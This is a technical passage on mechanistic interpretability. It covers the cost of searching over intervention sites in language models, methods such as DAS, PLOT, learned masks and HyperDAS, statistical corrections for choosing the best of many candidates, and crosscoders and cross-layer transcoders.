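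The tests don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel on extra hardware. A thousand GPUs would test all the pairs in about 17 days, but the triples would take more than 23 years. Full-vector swaps are less precise but need no training. With 200 input pairs per candidate, testing all pairs of sites this way would take 243 million runs of the model.

Aligning two variables at once raises the count further, to $3^{1560}$ assignments, because each site can belong to the first variable, the second or neither.

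Researchers have usually kept the search small by fixing most of the choices in advance. Geiger and colleagues tested alignments on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For 14 variables and 11 layers, they ran 154 experiments that took 1.15 hours each on average, or about a week of computing in total. They chose the token positions for each variable by hand and used the same positions in every layer. An input has about 27 tokens, so a single layer has about 134 million possible sets of positions. Choosing by hand excluded nearly all of these sets, so the experiments could not have found a variable stored at other positions.

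### What the order of tokens rules out

Because Gemma-2-2B passes no information from later tokens to earlier ones, a swap changes nothing at positions before the first token where the base and source prompts differ. Experimenters can therefore shrink the search by writing prompts that first differ at a late token. For example, to study the position of the correct option, they can keep the fact and the question the same and only rearrange the colours among the options.

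Suppose the options start at token 30 of 60. This leaves 31 positions and 806 sites. After the last layer, only the final token's vector affects the prediction, so another 30 sites drop out. The remaining 776 sites form 300,700 pairs. At the last token, a full-width swap overrides any swap at a lower layer, which makes 325 of these pairs redundant. Running DAS on the remaining pairs would take about 11 years instead of 45.

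The overriding argument applies only at the last token. At earlier tokens, attention can carry information from the lower site to later tokens before the higher swap takes place, so the researcher can't discard either site without a test. The argument therefore removes far fewer than the 49% of the original 1.2 million pairs in which one site lies downstream of the other.

The first kind of pruning doesn't work for BERT. Its tokens attend in both directions, so a difference near the end of the prompt can change the vectors at all positions from the first layer onwards.

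### Testing sites one at a time

The simplest way to avoid testing combinations is to test each site on its own, keep the best few and swap them together. A more careful method, greedy selection, keeps the best single site, tests every other site in combination with it, adds the one that helps most, and repeats. Choosing five of the 1,560 sites this way takes 7,790 tests, compared with about 76 trillion for all sets of five. At the time per test given above for DAS, those 7,790 tests would still take 106 days.

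Greedy selection needs some improvement at each step to guide it. In the network that follows the majority of three copies, swapping one copy never changes the output, so the three copies score the same as the 1,557 irrelevant sites. The search has to pick its first site at random, with a 3 in 1,560 chance of picking a copy. A variable split into ten binary digits at ten sites is nearly as hard to find. Swapping one digit gives the predicted output in 1 of 1,023 cases, so a test with 200 input pairs will usually have no successes. In Cheng and Zhang's few-shot experiments, patching a few answer tokens did almost nothing, which suggests that real models can behave like this.

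Both networks have large interaction terms, which single-site tests can't detect. One can try to get around this by starting with a large set and removing sites for as long as the joint swap keeps working. With three copies and a majority rule, this procedure would remove one copy, notice that removing another breaks the effect, and stop with two. (It would then wrongly treat the third copy as irrelevant.)

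A large set that works is hard to find. Swapping all 1,560 sites at full width makes the model give the source's answer. In the example about the sky, the position hypothesis predicts a different answer, so the search would start with an accuracy of zero and have no accuracy to preserve. The starting set must be large enough to contain the variable but small enough to leave the rest of the base prompt intact, so choosing it requires a rough idea of where the variable is.

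### Rankings that ignore token positions

Even testing every site once can be expensive in a large model, so many automated methods estimate the effects from gradients. These methods usually score connections between components. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, the estimate is

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*}-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M.$$

$M$ is the measured output, such as the difference between two logits. The vectors $z_u$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the outputs of $u$ on the base and source inputs, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. A single backward pass computes all the gradients. Because the estimate is linear, the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores, so the method can't detect connections that matter only in combination.

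Most automated methods then sum each connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two ways this distorts the ranking. If a connection scores +5 at one token and −5 at another, the total is zero and the connection seems irrelevant. A connection that scores 0.5 at each of twenty tokens totals 10 and ranks above one that scores 8 at a single token.

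They measured both distortions in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. For the first, they compared a ranking in which scores of opposite sign can cancel with one in which they can't. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with only 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different samples of the data. For the second, they compared adding the absolute scores over positions with taking the largest one. These rankings differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

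Their own method scores each connection separately at each position, including attention connections between positions. An attention head's output at a later token depends on that token's query and on the earlier token's key and value. The method replaces one of these vectors with its source value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient only to estimate how the new output affects $M$.

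Scoring each position separately makes the list of candidates much longer. A 60-token prompt has 1,830 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier token. Three connections per pair make 5,490 candidates per head, or about 790,000 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Gradients make it practical to score a list this long.

To combine scores from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans that play the same role across prompts, and call this division a schema. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" in one example and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "Subject". The method adds up the scores within each span, averages them over the examples and builds a circuit from the spans. Spans also solve the problem of pairing positions between prompts, provided that they always occur in the same order.

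A language model can write the schema, but it needs information about the network being studied. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only the prompts, it put all four digits of a year into one span. When they also marked the tokens that strongly influenced the network's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema does. The resulting circuits were about as good as those from human schemas.

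In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that distinguish token positions reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that don't. On the task about years, they used orders of magnitude fewer. These circuits show which connections the model needs to produce its answer, but they aren't alignments because they don't assign those connections to a variable. A researcher therefore still has to test candidate sites with interchange interventions.

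Testing spans instead of single tokens can greatly reduce the compute those tests need. With eight spans instead of 60 tokens, Gemma-2-2B has 208 candidate sites and 21,528 pairs, and DAS on all pairs would take about ten months if a span took no more compute than a token. Each candidate then intervenes jointly on all tokens of a span, but scores with opposite signs can again cancel within a span.

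### Matching effects by optimal transport

PLOT, a four-step method from Chang and colleagues, ranks sites by how a swap changes the output and compares that change with the high-level model's prediction.

The method begins with a description of each intervention's effect, called an effect signature. For the multiple-choice task, the signatures came from 200 pairs of prompts. In some pairs the source prompt rearranges the colours, in others it has new letters, and in the rest it makes both changes. Suppose setting the position variable to its source value changes the high-level model's answer from B to D. The effect is then −1 for B, +1 for D and 0 for the other 24 letters. For a swap in the network, the effect is the change in the logits of the 26 letters. Averaging within each of the three groups of prompts gives 78 numbers per variable and per site, which are then rescaled to make the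 two kinds of signature comparable.

The second step matches variables to sites. Let $u_i$ be the signature of variable $i$ and $v_j$ that of site $j$, with $m$ variables and $n$ sites. Optimal transport finds the weights $\Pi_{ij}\ge 0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=\frac1m,\qquad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=\frac1n.$$

A site gets a large weight for a variable if their signatures are similar. (In practice, there is an additional term that smooths the weights and speeds up the computation.)

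The last constraint causes trouble because it gives every site the same total weight, even an irrelevant one. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable has to take the weight of 13 layers. In all five runs, this version selected layer 6 for the position variable, and the swap at that layer had an accuracy of zero. Chang and colleagues therefore relaxed the constraint so that sites could remain unmatched. The method then chose layer 17 or 19, with accuracies of 69% to 78%.

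In the third step, PLOT keeps the $K$ sites with the largest weights and rescales these weights to sum to 1. At each site, it adds the difference between source and base, multiplied by the site's weight and by an overall strength $\lambda$. It chooses $K$ and $\lambda$ using a separate set of prompts. In the final step, it measures the intervention's accuracy on new prompts.

PLOT computes the signatures with one swap per site and input pair, so the number of swaps in this step grows in proportion to the number of sites. It then considers only the top site, the top two, and so on, rather than every combination. A member of a three-way majority vote has a signature of zero, so its signature doesn't distinguish it from an irrelevant site.

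A two-stage version first selects one layer for each variable and then searches for the best directions within that layer. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B at the last token, averaged over five runs and both variables, with ± showing the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Layers in the intervention | IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | one | 0.896 ± 0.021 | 510 |
| PLOT selects the layer, then DAS | one | 0.875 ± 0.029 | 25 |
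| PLOT in two stages | one | 0.861 ± 0.053 | 68 |
| PLOT in one stage | several allowed | 0.838 ± 0.044 | 125 |

Both pure PLOT rows use principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The biggest saving comes from using PLOT to choose the layer and running DAS only there. This takes 20 training runs instead of 520 and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Assuming the time for everything except training grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the same procedure would take about six hours for all 60 positions, compared with 21 days for full DAS. It would still choose only one layer and one token per variable.

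Interventions that could combine layers did no better than those restricted to one layer. In the run that Chang and colleagues detail, the one-stage version used five layers between 14 and 23 for the position and three layers between 20 and 24 for the letter. Average accuracy for the position was 0.764 with both the one-stage and two-stage versions. For the letter, it was 0.912 with one stage and 0.958 with two.

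This comparison is weak evidence about whether a variable can occupy several sites, because the search covered only the last token. At that token, a late enough layer can hold the whole variable even if it was spread over many tokens in earlier layers. All the layers in the one-stage version also shared a limit of 1,152 dimensions.

A second experiment, on a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, has a similar limitation. Interventions across time steps reached 0.900, and interventions on a single step reached 0.936. Information passes between steps only through the hidden state, so one step should be enough for each carry digit. Neither task tests PLOT on a variable that requires several sites.

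The strength $\lambda$ also affects the interpretation. On the multiple-choice task, $\lambda$ could be as high as 30 with at most five sites. At that strength, the average site would move at least six times the distance from its original value to its source value. Such an intervention is closer to steering than to an interchange intervention.

Optimal transport may not be essential. Chang and colleagues also ranked layers, and then groups of neurons within a layer, by the accuracy of swapping each one alone. This reached 0.853 in 24 minutes, while optimal transport with the standard signature reached 0.833 in 49 minutes on the same groups of neurons. An alternative signature, which records how much the output changes but not toward which letter, raised the optimal transport result to 0.862, but it lowered the result of the one-stage version from 0.596 to 0.009. Without the direction of the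 change, the method probably cannot reliably distinguish a site that produces the right letter from one that just disrupts the answer.

### Learned masks

A mask turns the choice of a set into a problem for gradient descent. Each candidate gets a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and training uses a mixture of the two runs:

$$h_j \leftarrow (1-m_j)\,h_{j,\mathrm{base}} + m_j\,h_{j,\mathrm{source}}.$$

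Each candidate, which can be a neuron, a principal component or a whole site, is given a number. The optimiser adjusts all the numbers together so that the network's output matches the high-level prediction. The experimenter then rounds each number to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary swap of the selected candidates. When the candidates are whole sites, a 60-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B needs only 1,560 numbers, although there are $2^{1560}$ possible sets of sites.

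Masks have an advantage over rankings because the optimiser evaluates each candidate while others are also partly swapped. In the majority network, for example, swapping one copy can have an effect when the other two are halfway to their source values. But the result depends on the starting point, and a mask that starts close to zero can get stuck where greedy selection does.

Rounding the mask can also fail, because a network may respond to a half-swapped vector in a way that no combination of complete swaps reproduces. Training requires pairs in which the predicted answer differs from the source's answer, because otherwise a mask that swaps everything will fit perfectly.

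On the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues report that masks over principal components reached an IIA of 0.857 in 15 minutes, practically the same IIA as two-stage PLOT in less than a quarter of the time. Masks over individual neurons reached only 0.725, and masks over the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few learned directions, reached 0.756. The choice of candidates therefore mattered more than the choice between masks and PLOT. In the run they describe, each mask covers a single layer, so these results don't show how well the approach works across layers or tokens.

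### Learning which tokens to pair

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do the search, and it can choose different tokens for every pair of prompts. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. Given the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", swapping the country should make the model continue with "France". Swapping a different attribute of the city should leave the answer unchanged. The benchmark score, a percentage, averages how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone.

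HyperDAS works within one layer, which the experimenter chooses. A second transformer, called a hypernetwork, reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the internal vectors of both runs. It produces a score $g_{bc}$ for each combination of a base token $b$ and a source token $c$, and a score $g_{b0}$ for leaving the base token alone. During training, the replacement value for a base token is the weighted sum

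$$\tilde h_b = g_{b0}\,h_{\mathrm{base}}(b)+\sum_c g_{bc}\,h_{\mathrm{source}}(c).$$

The hypernetwork also chooses the subspace. It produces a vector $v$ and reflects a shared set of directions $R'$:

$$R = R'\left(I-\frac{2\,vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\right).$$

A reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the rows of $R$ are still suitable for a DAS swap. One hypernetwork can therefore provide a different subspace for each attribute. HyperDAS then swaps the subspace at all selected base tokens. For the final test, it replaces the soft scores with definite choices, keeping a pair of base and source tokens only if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. Each base token is then matched with at most one source token, and vice versa.

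HyperDAS scored 84.7 on average, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always uses the last token of the entity's name. It intervened on several tokens at once in 53% of cases. Training HyperDAS for one attribute took 2.4 times as much computation as training DAS, but it replaces a separate search over token positions. For all 23 attributes, HyperDAS needed 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with 110 for DAS.

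It is less clear what the higher score shows about where the attributes are located. HyperDAS usually read the value from the last token of a city's name in the source prompt and wrote it to the second-to-last token of the city's name in the base prompt. An ordinary alignment uses the same sites for reading and writing a variable, so this intervention doesn't test one. When Sun and colleagues forced the hypernetwork to treat both prompts symmetrically, the average score fell to 76.9, hardly better than the score with the fixed token.

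The scores behind that average vary widely. For cities, the symmetric version scored 84 and the fixed token 67, but for verbs the symmetric version scored 63 and the fixed token 77. Choosing the tokens automatically can therefore help even with symmetric sites, though not reliably. Sun and colleagues don't report how HyperDAS performs when limited to one token, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from joint interventions.

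A powerful hypernetwork can also find solutions that reveal nothing about the model. If it had access to the part of the base prompt that specifies the queried attribute, it could intervene at a token that affects the output when the answer should change, and not intervene otherwise. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork.

HyperDAS also penalises source tokens that are paired with several base tokens, and the strength of this penalty is critical. Without it, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's subject into most of the base tokens. With too strong a penalty, it blended all the source vectors together. In an example with occupations, these two faulty versions and the properly trained one all scored about 94% with soft weights, but the faulty versions failed once each token had to have a single partner. Good training accuracy is therefore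 no evidence that the optimiser has found a meaningful set of sites, so the final test has to use complete swaps.

HyperDAS works on one layer at a time, so it doesn't search for sets of sites that span layers. A researcher can repeat the training at each layer but has to find combinations of layers by other means. Crosscoders, which learn features that span layers, are an attempt to shorten the list of candidates.

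### The best of many candidates

A search that tests more candidates is also more likely to select one that scored well by chance. Suppose every candidate has a true IIA of 80%, and we test each on 200 pairs of inputs, with independent errors. The best of 26 candidates will typically score about 85.5%, the best of 1,560 about 89%, and the best of 1.2 million about 92.5%. In practice, the errors are not independent, because researchers test all candidates on the same inputs and neighbouring sites behave similarly. This makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

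The most direct remedy is to select the set on some inputs and measure its accuracy on others, as Chang and colleagues do. The result is a fair measure of the selected set's accuracy as long as nobody changes the search after seeing the result.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes reporting such results with confidence intervals that remain valid under the way researchers actually run these experiments. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For a single candidate and a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the measured average $\hat\theta_n$ differs from the true average $\theta$ by at most

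$$|\hat\theta_n-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If we compare $K$ candidates and want all their intervals to hold at once, the simplest correction is to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. The table shows this correction applied to our counts at 95% confidence.

| Candidates compared | Margin with 200 input pairs | Input pairs for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.6 points | 740 |
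| 26 | ±13.2 points | 1,390 |
| 1,560 | ±16.6 points | 2,210 |
| 1,216,020 | ±21.0 points | 3,540 |

The number of input pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. Covering all $2^{1560}$ subsets would take about 217,000 input pairs, and the guarantee would then hold for whichever set the search returns. Testing only the selected set on new data takes 740 pairs for the same margin.

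Researchers also tend to check results during an experiment and stop once they seem clear, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are valid after every number of tests simultaneously. One construction divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among the steps, giving step $n$ a share of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, so that the shares add up to $\delta$. After 200 tests, this makes the margin for a single candidate ±19 points instead of ±9.6.

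A betting method gives much tighter intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores $B_t$ will differ from $m$:

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big).$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_t$, can depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out every value of $m$ for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

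Asiaee applied both methods to a circuit of 13 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring these heads in a corrupted prompt recovered an estimated 97% of the original difference between the two names' logits. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true figure is at least 90%, and the method based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,875. To compare two sets of sites, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and computing an interval for the difference, which often varies much less than the separate scores.

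An interval applies only to the interventions the researcher has declared. In an experiment with a network that recognises handwritten digits, one simplified version matched the original in 98% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. Reports on joint interventions should therefore state how the researcher chose the base and source inputs, and how many sets of sites the search considered.

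The framework also lets an experimenter focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, and corrects for this by giving over-represented interventions less weight. This had limited benefit in the tests on the digit network. To establish that one simplified network agreed with the original in less than 70% of cases, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and a method that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To establish that another network was at least 90% accurate, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, and the method that learned from failures needed 3,800.

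Asiaee suggests building confidence sequences into the search, so that it can drop weak candidates early and spend more tests on promising ones. None of the paper's experiments do this for sets of sites, and Asiaee leaves interventions across several layers to future work. For joint interventions, the search should apply such a rule to complete sets. If it dropped individual sites for having no effect alone, it would reject all three sites that determine an output by majority vote, after few tests and with high confidence.

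## Crosscoders and other features that span layers

A search over sets of sites treats every layer as a separate candidate, even if a variable keeps the same role through ten layers in a row. Crosscoders extend sparse autoencoders, which work on one layer at a time, by learning features that have a direction at each of several layers. This groups the layers in advance, so an experimenter can swap one feature instead of assembling a set of sites.

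A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, or dictionary. The dictionary can have more directions than the vector has entries, because the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Each item in the dictionary is called a feature. Its encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given token, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the sum. Training adjusts both vectors so that the sum comes close to the original vector while few features are active. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a kind of word, although training uses no labels. But each layer has its own autoencoder, so a concept that persists for ten layers appears as ten features with no link between them.

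### One dictionary for several layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on several layers together. Feature $k$ has an encoder vector $e_{\ell,k}$ and a decoder vector $d_{\ell,k}$ at every layer $\ell$, but only one activation at each token position $i$:

$$f_k(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell,k}^{\top}\,h(\ell,i)+b_k\Big).$$

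The constant $b_k$ sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer from the same activations, using that layer's decoder vectors and a constant vector $c_\ell$:

$$\hat h(\ell,i)=\sum_k f_k(i)\,d_{\ell,k}+c_\ell.$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty with strength $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert h(\ell,i)-\hat h(\ell,i)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k(i)\sum_{\ell}\lVert d_{\ell,k}\rVert.$$

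The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the sum of the lengths (norms) of its decoder vectors. At the same activation, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore has four times the penalty of one that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining the decoder vectors end to end and using the length of the result, which would make the penalty only twice as large. They preferred the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable to that of separate autoencoders.

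In a hypothetical example, two features are present in five successive layers, and MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into a third feature, which then persists. Separate autoencoders need 13 features, one for each layer in which each of the three appears, and many arrows that only show a feature causing itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder needs only three features because the layers share one dictionary.

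The design has several variants, which differ in what a feature reads and what it helps to reconstruct.

| Design | Reads from | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one layer | the same layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers | all layers |
| Locally masked crosscoder | a window of neighbouring layers | the same window |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
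| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

The equations above describe the acausal version. Its features can't be nodes in the network's causal graph, because a feature activation that helps to reconstruct layer 5 may depend on what the network computes at layer 15. This doesn't prevent an interchange intervention, since the experimenter can finish both runs before computing any feature activations. But the intervention may write information into layer 5 that the network doesn't compute until a later layer.

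### Measurements on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, like those shown at a lab meeting. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, which indicates that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much training compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it could describe the whole model's activity with few active features, because a feature that spans many layers counts only once.

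Restricting the layers did not produce an obviously better compromise. The loss improved steadily, without levelling off, as the window in the locally masked version grew from one layer to all 18. The weakly causal version needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the acausal one.

Most features were strongest at one layer and faded above and below it, sometimes suddenly, but many had substantial decoder norms across most or all of the layers. This spread would fit a variable that several layers build together, though Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer might produce the feature and the next amplify it.

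The decoder directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the norm stayed high, although they were much more stable than chance would predict. In a separate crosscoder trained on the vectors before and after an MLP, features present on both sides also tended to have only loosely related directions. A direction that is right at layer 8 may therefore be wrong at layer 12. A crosscoder provides a direction for each layer, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) would have to learn each one separately.

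### One token position at a time

The encoder sums over layers, not tokens, so a crosscoder feature joins the layers at one token position. A feature can still have a high activation at several tokens, because the same dictionary applies to each one, but the crosscoder doesn't represent any connection between them. Barez and colleagues likewise define causal crosscoders as reading earlier layers only at the current position.

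In the multiple-choice task, information about the correct option may be present at the four option letters and later at the last token. A crosscoder can remove the need to choose layers at each of these five positions, but the experimenter still has to choose the positions, swap features at each one, and find out which attention heads carry the information from the letters to the last token.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, ran into this limit with almost the same task. They asked a model in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. Their method draws a graph of how features cause a particular output. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention made that selection. They had to do further manual work to find three features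 that appear to fire on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, and the features would be natural candidates for the variable "which option is correct".

### Swapping one feature

To swap feature $k$ at position $i$, the experimenter runs the base and source inputs, computes the feature's activation in each run, and takes the difference. With $p(i)$ as the source position paired with $i$, the intervention is

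$$\Delta=f_k^{\mathrm{source}}(p(i))-f_k^{\mathrm{base}}(i),\qquad h(\ell,i)\leftarrow h_{\mathrm{base}}(\ell,i)+\Delta\,d_{\ell,k}\ \text{ for every layer }\ell.$$

If the feature has activation 1 on the base input and 3 on the source input, the intervention adds twice the feature's decoder vector for each layer to that layer's activations. A feature that is inactive in both runs can be ignored, because the difference between its activations is zero.

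No crosscoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, so the original vector is the reconstruction plus an error, $h=\hat h+\varepsilon$. The update above keeps the base run's error. Writing only the edited reconstruction into the network would remove the error at every layer, which could change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Part of the variable may be stored in the base error, so keeping that error can leave the swap incomplete. Even if the experimenter swaps every feature, the result is $\hat h_{\mathrm{source}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{base}}$, which still contains anything the dictionary missed from the base input. Swapping only the error, which gives $\hat h_{\mathrm{base}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{source}}$, shows what the error contributes.

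In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both experiments between two models instead of two inputs. They put the activations of the Gemma-2-2B base model into the middle of its chat version, then replaced either the features or the error with the chat model's own. They measured the distance between the resulting output distribution and the unmodified chat model's. Replacing all the features reduced this distance by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. Replacing only the error reduced it slightly more over full responses, but much less over those nine tokens. A crosscoder can therefore miss a large part of what determines the output, and how much it misses depends on which outputs the experimenter measures.

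A feature swap also gives weaker guarantees than a swap with DAS. A DAS swap sets the chosen coordinates exactly to their source values and changes nothing else at the site, but a crosscoder's encoder and decoder are separate vectors. If we encode the edited layers again, the input to the ReLU of any feature $j$ has changed by

$$\Delta\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell,j}^{\top}\,d_{\ell,k}.$$

The sum would have to equal 1 for $j=k$, so that encoding the edited vectors gives the feature its source value, and 0 for every other feature. Training enforces neither condition, so an experimenter should encode the edited vectors and check which features have changed.

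### Why adding at every layer overshoots

The update for a residual-stream crosscoder specifies the total shift at each layer. Adding it to the shift carried up from lower layers gives the wrong total, as in the earlier example where adding $d$ four times gave a shift of $4d$. Suppose $\Delta=2$ and the decoder vectors at three layers point in the same direction, with lengths 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The intended shifts are 2, 3 and 3. If the experimenter adds these at successive layers and the network carries each one forward unchanged, the shifts become 2, 5 and 8.

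Overwriting each layer with its precomputed vector avoids this but also discards the network's own response at that position. At the last token of the prompt, only the highest full-width overwrite affects the output, so swapping a crosscoder feature at all layers has the same effect as swapping it only at the highest one. If that layer is the final one, the experiment tests only how the decoder vector directly affects the output scores. The span of a feature matters at earlier tokens, where attention heads at many layers can read the changed vectors.

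A less disruptive version corrects the vector only along the decoder direction. Let $h_{\mathrm{now}}$ be the current vector in the modified run and $u_\ell=d_{\ell,k}/\lVert d_{\ell,k}\rVert$ the decoder direction with length one. The update at each layer (with the token position omitted) is

$$h(\ell)\leftarrow h_{\mathrm{now}}(\ell)+\Big[\Delta\lVert d_{\ell,k}\rVert-u_\ell^{\top}\big(h_{\mathrm{now}}(\ell)-h_{\mathrm{base}}(\ell)\big)\Big]u_\ell.$$

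The bracketed term is the part of the intended shift still missing. In the example, it is 2 at the first layer, 1 at the second and 0 at the third. The intervention preserves changes in other directions, so later layers at the same token can respond to the swap.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues use a related dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the MLPs' computation instead of describing the residual stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is the sum of the contributions from all features that read at layer $\ell$ or below. These contributions are separate terms in the residual stream, so they are supposed to accumulate.

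They trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only next tokens that the original model predicted correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.

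Adding a feature's decoder vectors during an ordinary run can still count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3. The layer 3 MLP's output may depend on what layer 2 writes. In that case, adding the feature's vector at layer 2 already changes the output at layer 3, and adding its vector at layer 3 supplies the same contribution again.

Their solution, called constrained patching, computes all the changed MLP outputs from the base run before the modified run begins. For a feature that reads at layer $s$ and a range that ends at layer $r$, it sets

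$$m(\ell,i)\leftarrow m_{\mathrm{base}}(\ell,i)+\Delta\,d_{k\to\ell}\quad\text{for } s\le\ell\le r,$$

where $d_{k\to\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention. Above layer $r$, they compute as usual. For an interchange intervention, $\Delta$ would be the difference between the source and base activations. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the base activation $a$ by a factor $M$ instead, which gives $\Delta=(M-1)a$. With their common choice of $M=-1$, the feature moves from $a$ to $-a$.

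The range has to end before the last layer, because otherwise the intervention would fix all the affected MLP outputs and wouldn't test how the network responds. It also can't extend past the features whose response the experimenter wants to see. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features from layer 13 onwards. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended beyond it. For each group of features they patched in this prompt, they chose the end layer with the largest effect, so the reported effects are the best of several attempts.

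Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range as they respond to the change. This captures indirect effects, but errors can accumulate with repeated encoding and decoding.

The results of the interventions broadly matched the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, inverting the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the model computes the last digit separately from the approximate size of the sum. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, averaged over 20 prompts.

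Some of this agreement follows from the method. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their base values, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the graph. Effects on features further along the chain are more informative. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the transcoder-based model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

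An interchange intervention on a variable such as the correct option's position would require changing two of these choices. If the position determines where an attention head looks for the letter, freezing the attention patterns blocks the effect that the high-level model predicts. The strength would also have to stay at the source value. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative multiples of a feature's activation to change the output, and when they inserted a feature from another prompt, they often used activations well above its typical level. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Ordinary source values might therefore fail to change the answer even if the feature has the right role.

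### Dictionaries that skip a step

A shared feature makes a circuit shorter, but the shorter circuit can differ from what the network does. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The collapsed version does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the interaction occurs in the original model, their cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

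The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a network in which the correct answer is known. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs "true" if the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second layer combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder with enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty reconstructed both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

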